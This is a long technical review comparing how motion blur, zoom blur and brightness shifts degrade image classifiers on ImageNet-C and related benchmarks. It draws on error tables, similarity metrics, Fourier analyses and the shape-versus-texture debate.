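Motion blur and zoom blur rank in the middle of the 15 corruptions by error. The three kinds of noise, glass blur and snow all do more damage, while frost, defocus, motion blur and contrast are too close together to rank. The average error over all 15 corruptions is 61%, the same as for motion blur. Brightness is unusually mild, with an error 15 points below that of JPEG compression, the next mildest. The gap between camera blur and brightness on this benchmark is therefore due at least as much to how little brightness shifts hurt as to how much blur does.

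Ranking by CE would change the order. Elastic transformation has the second-highest CE, at 85, but ranks twelfth in raw error. Its CE is high only because AlexNet's error on it was relatively low.

Contrast also depends on the lighting, and reducing it harms ResNet-50's accuracy as much as motion blur does, so not every change of light is as mild as a brightness shift. In 2016, by contrast, Dodge and Karam found reduced contrast much less harmful than blur. The two studies tested different networks, but they also used corruptions of different strengths, and a stronger loss of contrast in ImageNet-C could easily account for the difference.

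One failed experiment suggests that ResNet-50 is sensitive to even slight blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a denoising program on the test pictures before the network labelled them, hoping to reduce its errors on noisy pictures. Its mean corruption error (mCE) instead rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They think the program removed fine detail from pictures that had no noise, and that this subtle blurring cancelled the gains.

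A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests much smaller changes. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, in which the blur or brightness changes a little from one frame to the next, and counts how often the network changes its label between neighbouring frames. These scores, too, are fractions of AlexNet's. After conversion to raw rates, ResNet-50 switched labels in about 6.0% of steps for motion blur, 4.3% for zoom blur and 3.0% for brightness. The order of the two blurs is reversed from ImageNet-C, but brightness again did the least harm. The gap between the blurs and brightness is smaller here, though how much smaller is hard to judge because the step size was also a choice.

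### From AlexNet to a billion training pictures

The same conversion works for the CEs of other networks. The next table takes its CEs from Hendrycks and Dietterich for the first three networks and from Hendrycks and colleagues for the others. ResNeXt-101 is a larger relative of ResNet-50, and the version in the last row was first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures. The final column is the average of the two blur errors minus the brightness error.

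| Network | Clean error (%) | Motion blur (%) | Zoom blur (%) | Brightness (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 79 | 80 | 56 | 23 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 71 | 72 | 38 | 33 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 61 | 64 | 32 | 30 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 52 | 59 | 29 | 27 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 20.7 | 52 | 57 | 28 | 26 |
| ResNeXt-101 with Instagram pictures | 17.8 | 43 | 50 | 21 | 26 |

The gap grew by ten points between AlexNet and VGG-19. VGG-19 was much better at recognising clean photographs, and most of that improvement carried over to brightened photographs, but much less to blurred ones. Later networks narrowed the gap only slowly.

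Relative CE shows the same split. ResNet-50 scores 107 for motion blur and 110 for zoom blur, so these blurs added slightly more to its error than to AlexNet's. It scores 62 for brightness. Its relative mCE, the average over all corruptions, is 105, and Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. That average includes a clear improvement on brightness and a slight decline on the two blurs.

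However, AlexNet labelled only 56.5% of clean photographs correctly, so it could not have lost many more points than it did. It lost 62% of its correct answers to motion blur, compared with 49% for ResNet-50 and 31% for the network trained on Instagram pictures. By this measure, tolerance of motion blur improved, but tolerance of brightness improved faster, with losses of 23%, 11% and 4% for the same three networks.

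Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, offer a more careful way to separate robustness from general skill. They tested 204 ImageNet networks and found that many apparent gains in robustness came from networks simply being more accurate on ordinary photographs. They define effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is the accuracy on the standard test pictures, acc₂ the accuracy on the altered ones, and β(acc₁) the altered-picture accuracy that one would expect from a standard network with the same acc₁. In their example, one network falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the altered pictures, but it has lost 14 points where the first lost 5, and they would call the first more robust.

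Training on many more ordinary pictures did not close the gap between blur and brightness. The Instagram network trained on about a thousand times as many pictures as the others. Brightness shifts raised its error by only 3 points, but motion blur raised it by 25 and zoom blur by 32. A collection of that size must contain many overexposed photographs and some shaky ones, so training on real blur evidently helped only in part. Methods that deliberately alter the training pictures can lower blur error further.

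### Transformers and CLIP at the strongest setting

Since about 2021, much of the work on ImageNet-C has moved to vision transformers, networks that divide an image into square patches and pass information between all of them from the earliest layers. Many recent results come from research on test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network to the unlabelled images it receives in use. Papers in this field usually report the unadapted network's scores as a baseline, but they test only at severity 5, so their figures look much worse than the averages above and are not comparable with them.

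*Tempora* (2026) reports results for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the two can be compared directly. The table's CLIP row comes from *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026). CLIP learned from web pictures and their captions, and it can label a photograph without training on ImageNet. It compares the picture with a short text for each of the 1000 labels and picks the closest match. The errors in the table are 100% minus the published accuracies. The CLIP figures are presumably also for severity 5, the usual setting.

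| Network | Motion blur (%) | Zoom blur (%) | Brightness (%) | Average of all 15 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.3 | 77.5 | 40.9 | 81.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.9 | 55.2 | 22.3 | 44.5 |
| CLIP | 75.0 | 73.4 | 45.0 | 74.3 |

The error gap between motion blur and brightness shrank from 44 points in ResNet-50 to 25 in ViT-B/16, and the gap between zoom blur and brightness shrank only from 37 points to 33. But both networks made 2.1 times as many mistakes on motion blur as on brightness, and for zoom blur the ratio rose from 1.9 to 2.5.

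Part of the transformer's lead comes from its higher accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Tempora* includes results for ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs with the same labels, on which ViT-B/16 was 12 points more accurate than ResNet-50. Its lead was 19 points on brightness, 22 on zoom blur, 38 on motion blur and 54 on Gaussian noise. The leads on motion blur and noise are far larger than its lead on ordinary photographs would suggest, while the lead on zoom blur is only slightly larger than on brightness. ViT-B/16 was slightly more accurate on ImageNet photographs at the strongest brightness setting (77.7%) than on the unaltered ImageNet-V2 photographs (75.5%).

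The order of the corruptions changed as well. The three kinds of noise were the worst corruptions for ResNet-50 at severity 5, but for ViT-B/16 all four blurs were worse than any of the noises. Zoom blur moved from eleventh place for ResNet-50 to third for ViT-B/16, behind contrast and glass blur. Motion blur stayed sixth, so it was harder than zoom blur for ResNet-50 but easier for ViT-B/16. Brightness was the mildest corruption for both models.

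The transformer design alone can't explain the smaller gap for motion blur, because CLIP has a wider gap with the same design. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of CLIP whose image network is also a ViT-B/16. It labelled 66.7% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly and averaged 25.5% over the corruptions, almost the same as the 25.7% average behind the CLIP row above. If the two are the same model, its accuracy fell by about 12 points for brightness, 42 for motion blur and 40 for zoom blur. The gap between blur and brightness is therefore about 30 points for motion blur, wider than the other ViT-B/16's, and 28 for zoom blur. The training data, and the fact that CLIP never trained on the 1000 labels, probably matter more than the architecture.

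There is less evidence for self-supervised networks, which learn from pictures without labels or captions. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a large network of this kind that, with a simple classifier trained on its output, was more robust on ImageNet-C than the other models it was compared with. But that result is an overall score, which can improve without narrowing the gap between blur and brightness.

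*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) breaks its results down by corruption. A ResNet-50 with features from DINO, an earlier self-supervised method, reached 39% accuracy on motion blur, 41% on zoom blur and 59% on brightness. AlexNet reached 13%, 16% and 41% in the same tests. The average gap between brightness and the two blurs was about 26 points for AlexNet and 19 for the ResNet-50. But the ResNet-50 learned from correct labels, because it set the upper limit in an experiment on learning from a weaker network's labels. A network trained only on clean photographs would probably do worse on blur.

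### Letting the network adapt

Adaptation narrowed the gap between blur and brightness more than changing the architecture did. In *Tempora*, the most accurate method for ViT-B/16 raised accuracy from 53% to 69% on motion blur and from 45% to 68% on zoom blur, but only from 78% to 81% on brightness. Accuracy on brightness was still 12 points higher than on motion blur and 13 points higher than on zoom blur. For ResNet-50, the best methods brought accuracy to 48% on motion blur, 53% on zoom blur and 68% on brightness, cutting the gap by more than half.

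The network's original weights therefore leave much of the usable information in a blurred picture unused, as the retraining experiments of 2016 also showed. But the test conditions favoured adaptation, because the pictures arrived in batches of 64, all with the same corruption at the same severity, and the researchers reset the network before each new corruption. A phone that shakes during one photograph in twenty would not produce such uniform batches. The most accurate method for ViT-B/16 also took more than five times as long per batch as the unadapted network.

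Lighter methods may help little or not at all with blur. The prototype method in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* adjusts CLIP's stored representation of each label. It raised accuracy by 1.6 points on brightness and 0.6 on motion blur, but lowered it by 0.3 on zoom blur.

### The same networks on smaller pictures

CIFAR-100-C applies the same 15 corruptions to pictures 32 pixels wide, with 100 labels. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) gives severity-5 results for a ViT-B/16 trained on the clean pictures. Its accuracy was 72.8% on motion blur, 75.0% on zoom blur and 86.0% on brightness. CLIP scored 43.2%, 48.0% and 57.0%. Brightness is again the mildest corruption for both networks, but accuracy on the two blurs is only 9 to 14 points lower. For ViT-B/16, both blurs are among the six mildest corruptions, and Gaussian noise is the worst.

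The researchers then added small trainable parts to the network and trained them to undo corruptions. To test one corruption, they trained these parts on the other 14 and let the network adjust their strength to each new batch. Accuracy rose to 81.6% on motion blur and 85.1% on zoom blur, compared with 85.6% on brightness. For each blur, training on the other three blurs probably helped. This training departs substantially from the original benchmark's protocol, which specifies training on clean photographs.

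Even without this training, the gap on CIFAR-100-C is less than half the gap on ImageNet-C for a transformer of the same design. Fewer labels make the task easier, and a network trained on small pictures may rely less on fine detail. The corruption settings for small pictures are also milder.

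## Whether blur and brightness severities can be compared

ResNet-50 makes about twice as many mistakes on ImageNet-C's blurred photographs as on its brightened ones. That ratio depends on the severities Hendrycks and Dietterich chose, and they set the five levels separately for each corruption. At level 3, motion blur has a sigma of 8 pixels and brightness adds 0.3, but there is no common unit for comparing the two changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, says that the corruptions range "from negligible to pulverizing". If the blur settings are closer to pulverizing than the brightness settings, the higher error on blurred pictures may only mean that the benchmark blurs pictures more severely than it brightens them.

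Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that the same severity number can stand for very different amounts of distortion, even within one benchmark. Answering this objection requires a scale that applies to both blur and brightness. Researchers have used several, and the answer depends on which one we pick.

### Equal change in the pixels

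The simplest scale is how far the pixel values move. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared change. Engineers usually convert it to the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB). For intensities between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −20 · log₁₀(RMSE).

A lower PSNR means a larger change. Adding 0.3 to every pixel of a grey picture, with no clipping, gives an RMSE of 0.3 and a PSNR of 10.5 dB.

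Becker and colleagues measured PSNR for the ImageNet-C corruptions on photographs from COCO, a standard collection for testing object detectors.

| Severity | Motion blur (dB) | Zoom blur (dB) | Brightness (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8 | 19.1 | 21.7 |
| 2 | 21.8 | 18.1 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 17.8 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 19.1 | 17.2 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 18.5 | 16.9 | 9.4 |

Brightening changes real photographs a little less than the grey example, with 12.9 dB instead of 10.5 at severity 3, because pale pixels clip at white and only the largest of the three intensities in a coloured pixel rises by the full 0.3. The motion-blur figures hardly depend on the choice of photographs. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) reports 23.7 to 18.0 dB for ImageNet, within about half a decibel of the COCO value at every severity.

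A brightness shift at severity 2 changes pixel values more than the strongest motion blur or zoom blur. At severity 5, its mean squared error is about eight times that of motion blur and between five and six times that of zoom blur. Yet ResNet-50's classification error at severity 5 was 41% for brightness, 85% for motion blur and 78% for zoom blur. By this measure the objection fails, because brightness shifts change the pixels more but do less harm.

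Pixel distance predicts harm badly, so it is a weak basis for comparing severities. At severity 5, only snow changes the pixels more than brightness does, but brightness causes the fewest errors of the 15 corruptions for ResNet-50. JPEG compression and pixelation change the pixels least, with PSNRs of 24.4 and 23.5 dB, and both cause more errors than brightness. PSNR counts a uniform shift in full even if every edge stays visible. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, add that the same brightening can hide objects in a pale picture and reveal them in a dark one.

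### Equal change in structure

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures window by window. If μ stands for the mean intensity of a window, σ² for its variance and σₓᵧ for the covariance between the two versions, then, leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero,

SSIM = [2μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²)] · [2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)].

SSIM multiplies two factors, one comparing overall brightness and the other comparing the pattern of light and dark. Identical pictures score 1. A uniform brightness shift without clipping changes only the first factor, and raising a window's mean from 0.4 to 0.7 gives an SSIM of 0.86. Blur mostly changes the second factor. If blur leaves stripes with a fraction H of their original contrast, that factor is 2H/(1 + H²), which is 0.80 at half contrast and 0.20 at a tenth.

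SSIM can therefore rank distortions in the opposite order from PSNR, and it does so on real photographs. Becker and colleagues also measured a second set of distortions, taken from research on image quality. A uniform shift of all pixel values in that set gave a PSNR of 17.3 dB and an SSIM of 0.89. Motion blur produced only a seventh of that squared error (25.8 dB) but had a slightly lower SSIM of 0.87.

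At ImageNet-C's settings, *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* reports an SSIM of 0.73 for the mildest motion blur and 0.47 for the strongest. The nearest figure for brightness is in *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025), which reports an SSIM of 0.70 for computer-generated video frames with 0.39 added to their pixels. That is almost the shift at brightness severity 4, so a strong brightness shift seems to remove about as much structure as a motion blur between severity 1 and severity 2. The two papers used different pictures, and SSIM depends on how dark and detailed a picture is, but the mismatch is large. The objection holds here because, measured by lost structure, ImageNet-C blurs its pictures much harder than it brightens them, and some of the gap in errors may come from that choice.

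SSIM falls when an image loses local patterns, and this loss is one proposed reason why blur harms networks. Matching blur and brightness on SSIM therefore removes part of the effect we want to explain, so it can't show that the gap is only an artefact.

Oei and colleagues did match corruptions this way. They adjusted brightness and defocus until SSIM was 0.70, and motion and zoom blur until it was 0.75, which makes those two slightly milder. They tested nine optical-flow networks, which estimate how far each point moves between two video frames, rather than classifiers, and measured how much corrupting the frames changed the estimates. The median change was 0.45 pixels for brightness, 1.35 for motion blur and 1.88 for zoom blur. Only one network, SPyNet, reacted more to brightness than to motion blur, and none reacted more to brightness than to zoom blur.

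At equal SSIM, defocus changed the estimates by a median of only 0.55 pixels, about as little as brightness, so loss of sharpness alone did not do much more harm than brightening. Motion and zoom blur also displace what they smear, and a network that measures movement may register the displacement even if it copes well with the lost sharpness. Results from six stereo networks, which judge depth from two cameras side by side, are consistent with this. Zoom blur shifted their estimates by more than a pixel at 60 to 75% of points, compared with 6 to 20% for brightness and 10 to 20% for motion blur. These results are weak evidence of how a classifier would fare at equal SSIM, because a classifier only has to name the object.

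Matching blur and brightness severities on LPIPS, a learned measure that compares pictures through the responses of a trained network, would hide recognition networks' tolerance of brightness shifts, because that tolerance is built into the measure. LPIPS rates the 25.8 dB motion blur as a change of 0.21 and the 17.3 dB uniform shift as only 0.04. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) found LPIPS too insensitive to fog and to overall changes of contrast, and suggests that this is because its features come from a classifier, which ought to ignore lighting.

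LPIPS is more useful for comparing severities of the same corruption, but even then its scores do not always rise with severity. Zoom blur scores 0.444 at severity 2 and 0.431 at severity 3. The likely reason is that the code YAMLE adapted averages 16 magnified copies at severity 2 but only 11 at severity 3. The sharp original therefore makes up more of the blend at severity 3 (2/12) than at severity 2 (2/17).

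### Accuracy curves from mild to strong

Another approach is to vary each corruption gradually and see where accuracy starts to fall. Paul, Drolia and colleagues (2021) did this in *AQuA* while building a filter that discards poor video frames before a network processes them. They distorted ImageNet photographs by different amounts and plotted a classifier's accuracy, which started at about 90% (presumably top-5).

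Accuracy changed little when pictures were modestly brightened or darkened, but dropped steeply once the brightness index passed 1.25, where 1 is the original picture. Under motion blur and defocus, it fell almost linearly from the first small increases. Four other classifiers showed similar trends. The networks in the study included ResNet-101, DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and VGG-19. In one example, ResNet-101 mislabelled a picture with barely visible motion blur at 41.6% confidence, which is high given 1000 possible labels.

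If the index multiplies every intensity, as its starting value of 1 suggests, an index of 1.25 turns a mid-grey of 0.5 into 0.625. That change of 0.125 corresponds to 18 dB, about the same as ImageNet-C's strongest motion blur. The classifier thus tolerated brightening until it changed pixels roughly as much as the motion blur that makes ResNet-50 misclassify 85% of pictures. The steep drop beyond 1.25 probably comes from clipping. At an index of 2, everything brighter than mid-grey turns white, and Paul and colleagues trained their filter on indices up to 5.

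The shapes of the curves are weaker evidence than they look, because stretching or squeezing the horizontal axis can turn a straight line into a flat stretch followed by a steep drop. There is no natural way to convert a brightness index into a blur length. The motion-blur settings for the filter's training pictures also start at 5, probably in pixels. If the accuracy curves start there too, they would miss any harmless range below it. However, the 2016 tests by Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that such a range would be narrow, since a 5.3-pixel smear lowered VGG-16's top-5 accuracy by almost eight points. VLM-RobustBench, a 2026 test of vision-language models, is consistent with this, since it found that mild blur did more harm than strong brightness changes.

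### Equal visibility to people

One could also call two corruptions equally severe if they make a picture equally hard for people to use. How ugly the picture looks is a poor substitute for how hard it is to use. Paul and colleagues ran BRISQUE, a program that predicts human ratings of picture quality, on motion-blurred photographs. Its scores correlated only weakly (about 0.1) with a classifier's confidence in the correct label.

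Hu and colleagues instead measured recognition by showing about 2,000 people pictures for a fifth of a second and asking whether each one showed a car. The researchers expressed each corruption's strength as the share of visible information lost, from 0 to 1, much as Shen and colleagues later did. For each corruption, they looked for the strength at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the original pictures.

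People began to miss cars in ImageNet photographs when the loss of visible information reached 0.87 for brightening and 0.98 for defocus. (Another passage in the paper gives 0.80 for brightness, which would widen the difference.) A network that used pictures as people do should therefore handle defocus better than brightening at equal strength. But a car is recognisable from a coarse outline, so a task that needs finer detail might give a lower limit for defocus.

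Shen and colleagues placed ImageNet-C's pictures on this scale. The defocused ones lie between 0.2 and 0.8 and most of the brightened ones between 0.4 and 0.8, so brightness is not the gentler corruption by this measure. Both ranges lie below the points at which people started to miss cars. ResNet-50 nevertheless averaged 61% error on defocus and 32% on brightness. This is the best evidence against the objection, because the network does far worse on blur even though the two corruptions are roughly matched on a scale that reflects human vision.

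The human data don't support extending that result to camera movement. Shen and colleagues found that people's accuracy declined in much the same way under defocus, Gaussian, median and glass blur, but followed a different curve under motion blur. ImageNet-C's motion-blurred pictures also cover only 33% of the scale, compared with 59% for brightness. These figures give the width of each range but not its position, so they can't show which corruption is stronger. Neither group tested zoom blur on people.

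A comparison with image-quality research favours the objection for motion blur. Researchers in that field choose severity levels to span differences in quality that people can see. In the set that Becker and colleagues measured, the strongest motion blur has a PSNR of 23.8 dB, the same as the mildest in ImageNet-C. The strongest brightening has a PSNR of 10.2 dB, which falls between ImageNet-C's severities 4 and 5. ImageNet-C's motion blur therefore starts at about the strongest level in the image-quality set, while its brightness shifts cover much the same range as that set's. But people can still name objects in pictures they would rate as poor, so a scale of visible quality may end well before the point where recognition fails.

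### Which version of the claim survives

Motion and zoom blur harm classifiers more than brightness shifts do at equal ImageNet-C settings and at equal pixel change, and the comparison at equal pixel change is more convincing. When the changes are equally visible, the evidence supports the same conclusion for defocus blur but doesn't settle it for motion and zoom blur. At equal structural similarity (SSIM), the results for motion and zoom blur come from networks that estimate movement and depth rather than classify images, and the results for defocus blur show almost no difference from brightness shifts.

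None of this shows that blur causes more mistakes in everyday use, because that also depends on how often each fault occurs. Motion blur adds 37 percentage points to ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C and brightness adds only 8, so brightness shifts of that strength would have to occur between four and five times as often to cause as many extra mistakes. Paul and colleagues note that faults of exposure and colour are more common than some others, but they give no counts. For a fixed security camera that faces the sun every afternoon, brightness could easily be the bigger problem.

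## Fourier tests of whether lost fine detail explains the gap

Motion and zoom blur harm classifiers more than brightness shifts that change the pixels just as much. The usual explanation is that classifiers recognise objects largely by fine detail. Blur weakens fine detail before broad patterns, while a brightness shift mostly preserves both.

If lost fine detail explains the gap, an ordinary network should fail when fine detail is removed, training it to use broader patterns should lower its error on blur, and other corruptions that spare fine detail should be as mild as brightness shifts. The first two predictions have mostly held up, but results for fog and reduced contrast count against the third.

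### Recognising filtered photographs

The Fourier transform calculates how much of each stripe pattern an image contains. An experimenter can set some of these amounts to zero and reverse the transform to get a picture without those patterns. A low-pass filter keeps only the broad patterns, and a high-pass filter keeps only the fine ones.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on filtered photographs. Severe low-pass filtering reduced the pictures to little more than blobs of colour, but accuracy stayed above 30%. After severe high-pass filtering, people could see almost nothing, and the researchers had to stretch the contrast to print examples, yet networks still labelled about half of these pictures correctly. Patterns too faint for people to notice therefore carry a lot of information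 about the label, and ordinary training does not penalise a network for using them.

These networks had trained on filtered pictures, so the results show what information the patterns contain, not what an ordinary network uses. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) tested what a ResNet-50 uses after training on unfiltered photographs from 25 ImageNet categories. The network labelled 84.6% of unfiltered test pictures correctly. Removing all stripes with a cycle shorter than about 6 pixels lowered its accuracy to 77.2%, and raising the cutoff to about 11 pixels lowered it to 54.2%.

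Much of that loss is avoidable. Yin and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 with a built-in low-pass filter that removed horizontal and vertical stripes finer than about 10 pixels from every picture. With all 1000 labels to choose from, it labelled 70.8% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.2% for the ordinary version. As in the 2016 retraining experiments, the broad patterns contained most of the necessary information, but the ordinary network had not learned to recognize images from them alone.

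### How to read a Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues also measured how much each stripe pattern disturbs a network. They took one pattern at a time and added it to the test pictures:

X̃ = X + r · v · U(i,j).

X is the original picture, and U(i,j) is a stripe pattern scaled so that the squares of its pixel values sum to one. The number v sets the pattern's strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. The researchers applied the pattern to each colour channel separately, recorded the network's error rate, and coloured the point (i,j) on a map to show that rate. They repeated the test for every pattern to fill in the map, which they call a Fourier heat map.

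The centre of the map is zero frequency, and patterns get finer towards the edges. Each point's direction from the centre is the direction in which its stripes repeat. Error should be high near the centre for a network that relies on broad shading, and further out for one that reacts to fine detail.

For ImageNet, v was 15.7. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, this is a root-mean-square change of 15.7/224 = 0.07 per pixel, or a PSNR of 23 dB, which is about the same pixel change as the mildest motion blur in ImageNet-C. An ordinary ResNet-50 tolerated only the broadest patterns, and the worst patterns pushed its accuracy below 30%. At a strength of 24, some patterns pushed it below 10%, although people could still easily recognise the objects.

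A uniform brightness shift sits at the centre of the map because it adds the same number to every pixel, which is a pattern with zero frequency. The network's low error on brightened pictures is therefore consistent with its tolerance of patterns near the centre.

### What training with noise changed

To place each corruption on the same map, Yin and colleagues subtracted the clean picture from the corrupted one and measured the stripe patterns in the difference. They used CIFAR-10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's corruptions to 32-pixel-wide pictures from ten classes. Noise was spread evenly over all frequencies, which makes it high-frequency compared with photographs, whose energy is mostly in broad patterns. Many of the blurs also changed mainly high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast changed mainly low ones.

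These spectra helped explain why, in earlier research, adding Gaussian noise to the training pictures made networks better at handling noise and many kinds of blur, but worse at handling fog and reduced contrast. Adversarial training, in which the network trains on pictures with small changes calculated to make it fail, had a similar effect. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities. The last column is for a network with a built-in low-pass filter.

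| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 86 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 82 | 83 | 90 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 90 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 |

Training with noise raised accuracy on shot noise by 24 points, but lowered it by 18 points on fog and 25 on reduced contrast. The heat maps showed the same trade-off. Both noise training and adversarial training made the network more tolerant of fine stripes and less tolerant of the broadest ones. When the researchers added noise made up only of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many mistakes as the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks.

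Motion and zoom blur fit this pattern less well. Noise training helped only slightly with zoom blur and lowered accuracy on motion blur. Only the low-pass filter clearly helped with both. It reduced the average accuracy gap between brightness and the two blurs from 14 points to 2. About five points of that 12-point reduction came from lower accuracy on brightness, and the rest came from higher accuracy on blur.

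On the larger ImageNet pictures, the filter raised accuracy on zoom blur only from 37% to 42% and lowered accuracy on brightness from 70% to 62%. A software problem kept motion blur out of this test. The gain was probably small because strong camera blur removes much more than fine detail. The filter removed stripes finer than about 10 pixels, but ImageNet-C's strongest motion blur almost erases 30-pixel stripes perpendicular to the motion. A network that has learned to do without fine detail can still fail when medium-sized patterns disappear too.

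Zoom blur was also an exception in another test. Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mixture of changes to the training pictures, after removing the brightness and contrast changes. Accuracy rose on 11 of the 12 ImageNet corruptions they tested but fell on zoom blur, from 36.6% to 34.0%.

### Removing detail and adding noise

The heat map shows what happens when a pattern is added to a picture, whereas blur takes patterns away. Let X(f) be the strength of a stripe pattern in the original picture and Y(f) its strength in the corrupted one. Then

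noise: Y(f) = X(f) + N(f),

blur: Y(f) = H(f) · X(f),

where N is the noise and H is the transfer function of the blur.

One difference is that noise can be strong at any frequency, whatever the photograph contains, while blur can change a pattern by little more than the pattern's own strength. Photographs contain little fine detail compared with broad shading. In the ImageNet heat map, each added pattern raises and lowers the pixels by up to about 0.1. If a photograph contains the same fine pattern at a strength of 0.005, removing it changes each pixel by at most 0.005, a twentieth as much. High error on the heat map therefore doesn't prove that the network would fail without the pattern.

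A network may also react to patterns it doesn't need. Added stripes can activate its filters and drown out useful signals, much as a loud hum can drown out speech. Yet removing those stripes from a clean picture might do little harm.

A network can tolerate noise and still do badly on blurred pictures. Noisy training pictures still contain sharp edges, so the network can learn to find them despite the noise and keep relying on them. A network that Krishnamachari and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise scored 84.8% on clean pictures but only 36.7% when they removed stripes finer than 11 pixels, well below the ordinary network's 54.2%. In ImageNet tests by Yin and colleagues, training with noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 45% to 70% but left accuracy on zoom blur at 37%.

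Training on blur seems to help with noise more than training on noise helps with blur, since Jang and Tong's blur-trained networks also improved on several kinds of noise. A network that can recognise objects from broad patterns can ignore fine ones, whether blur has removed them or noise has hidden them.

### Texture and sharp edges

Another version of the fine-detail explanation concerns texture, meaning repeated surface patterns such as fur or brickwork. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a family that includes AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, recognise objects mainly by texture, while people mainly use shape.

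Their cue-conflict test used pictures in which shape and texture pointed to different answers. A program combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. The researchers made 1,280 such pictures, showed them briefly to people, and gave the same pictures to four networks. They then looked only at answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks chose it much less often:

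- AlexNet: 42.9%
- GoogLeNet: 31.2%
- ResNet-50: 22.1%
- VGG-16: 17.2%

AlexNet relied least on texture in this test, and VGG-16 relied on it most. On ImageNet-C, AlexNet also had the smallest gap between blur and brightness, and VGG-16's close relative VGG-19 had the largest. But this agreement only weakly supports the texture explanation, because AlexNet had few correct answers to lose.

Changing the training pictures gives a better test. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the object's shape but made its texture useless for finding the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures chose the shape in 81% of its cue-conflict answers, compared with 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It also did better than the ordinary network on every distortion in a separate set of tests except blur, on which it did worse.

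The researchers suggest that the paintings contained too much fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. A network can recognise objects by shape and still depend on detail that blur removes, because high frequencies can also convey shape. A line drawing, for example, shows shape without surface texture, but its thin lines are high-frequency patterns that blur quickly weakens.

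Training on a mix of stylised and ordinary pictures gave better results. On ImageNet-C, it lowered ResNet-50's Corruption Error for defocus blur from 75 to 70 and also helped with motion blur, but not with zoom blur. These gains might have come from greater use of shape or from more varied training pictures.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these two possibilities. They trained a small ResNet on 20 ImageNet categories, using either stylised pictures or edge maps, which show only the outlines in a photograph. Both kinds of training added ordinary photographs in a second stage. Of 400 cue-conflict pictures, the network with ordinary training classified 63 by shape, the one trained with stylised pictures 144, and the one trained with edge maps 155.

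Training on stylised pictures considerably improved accuracy on corruptions such as Gaussian blur, but training on edge maps did not. If the use of shape protected against blur, the edge maps should have helped at least as much. The most robust network was trained on stylised outlines blended with the original photographs. Adding the photographs restored the natural textures and sharply reduced the network's use of shape. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles made the networks more robust and that the greater use of shape was a by-product. Similarly, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a large 2024 evaluation by Gavrikov and Keuper, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, found that several assumptions linking biases such as the use of shape to robustness do not hold.

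Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also criticise the cue-conflict test itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave networks more texture than shape to go on. The textures also contained pieces of shape, such as parts of outlines. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

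Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges. They disturbed shape by cutting each picture into squares and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid mainly broke up the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also broke up smaller parts. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

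| Viewer | Weakened texture | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
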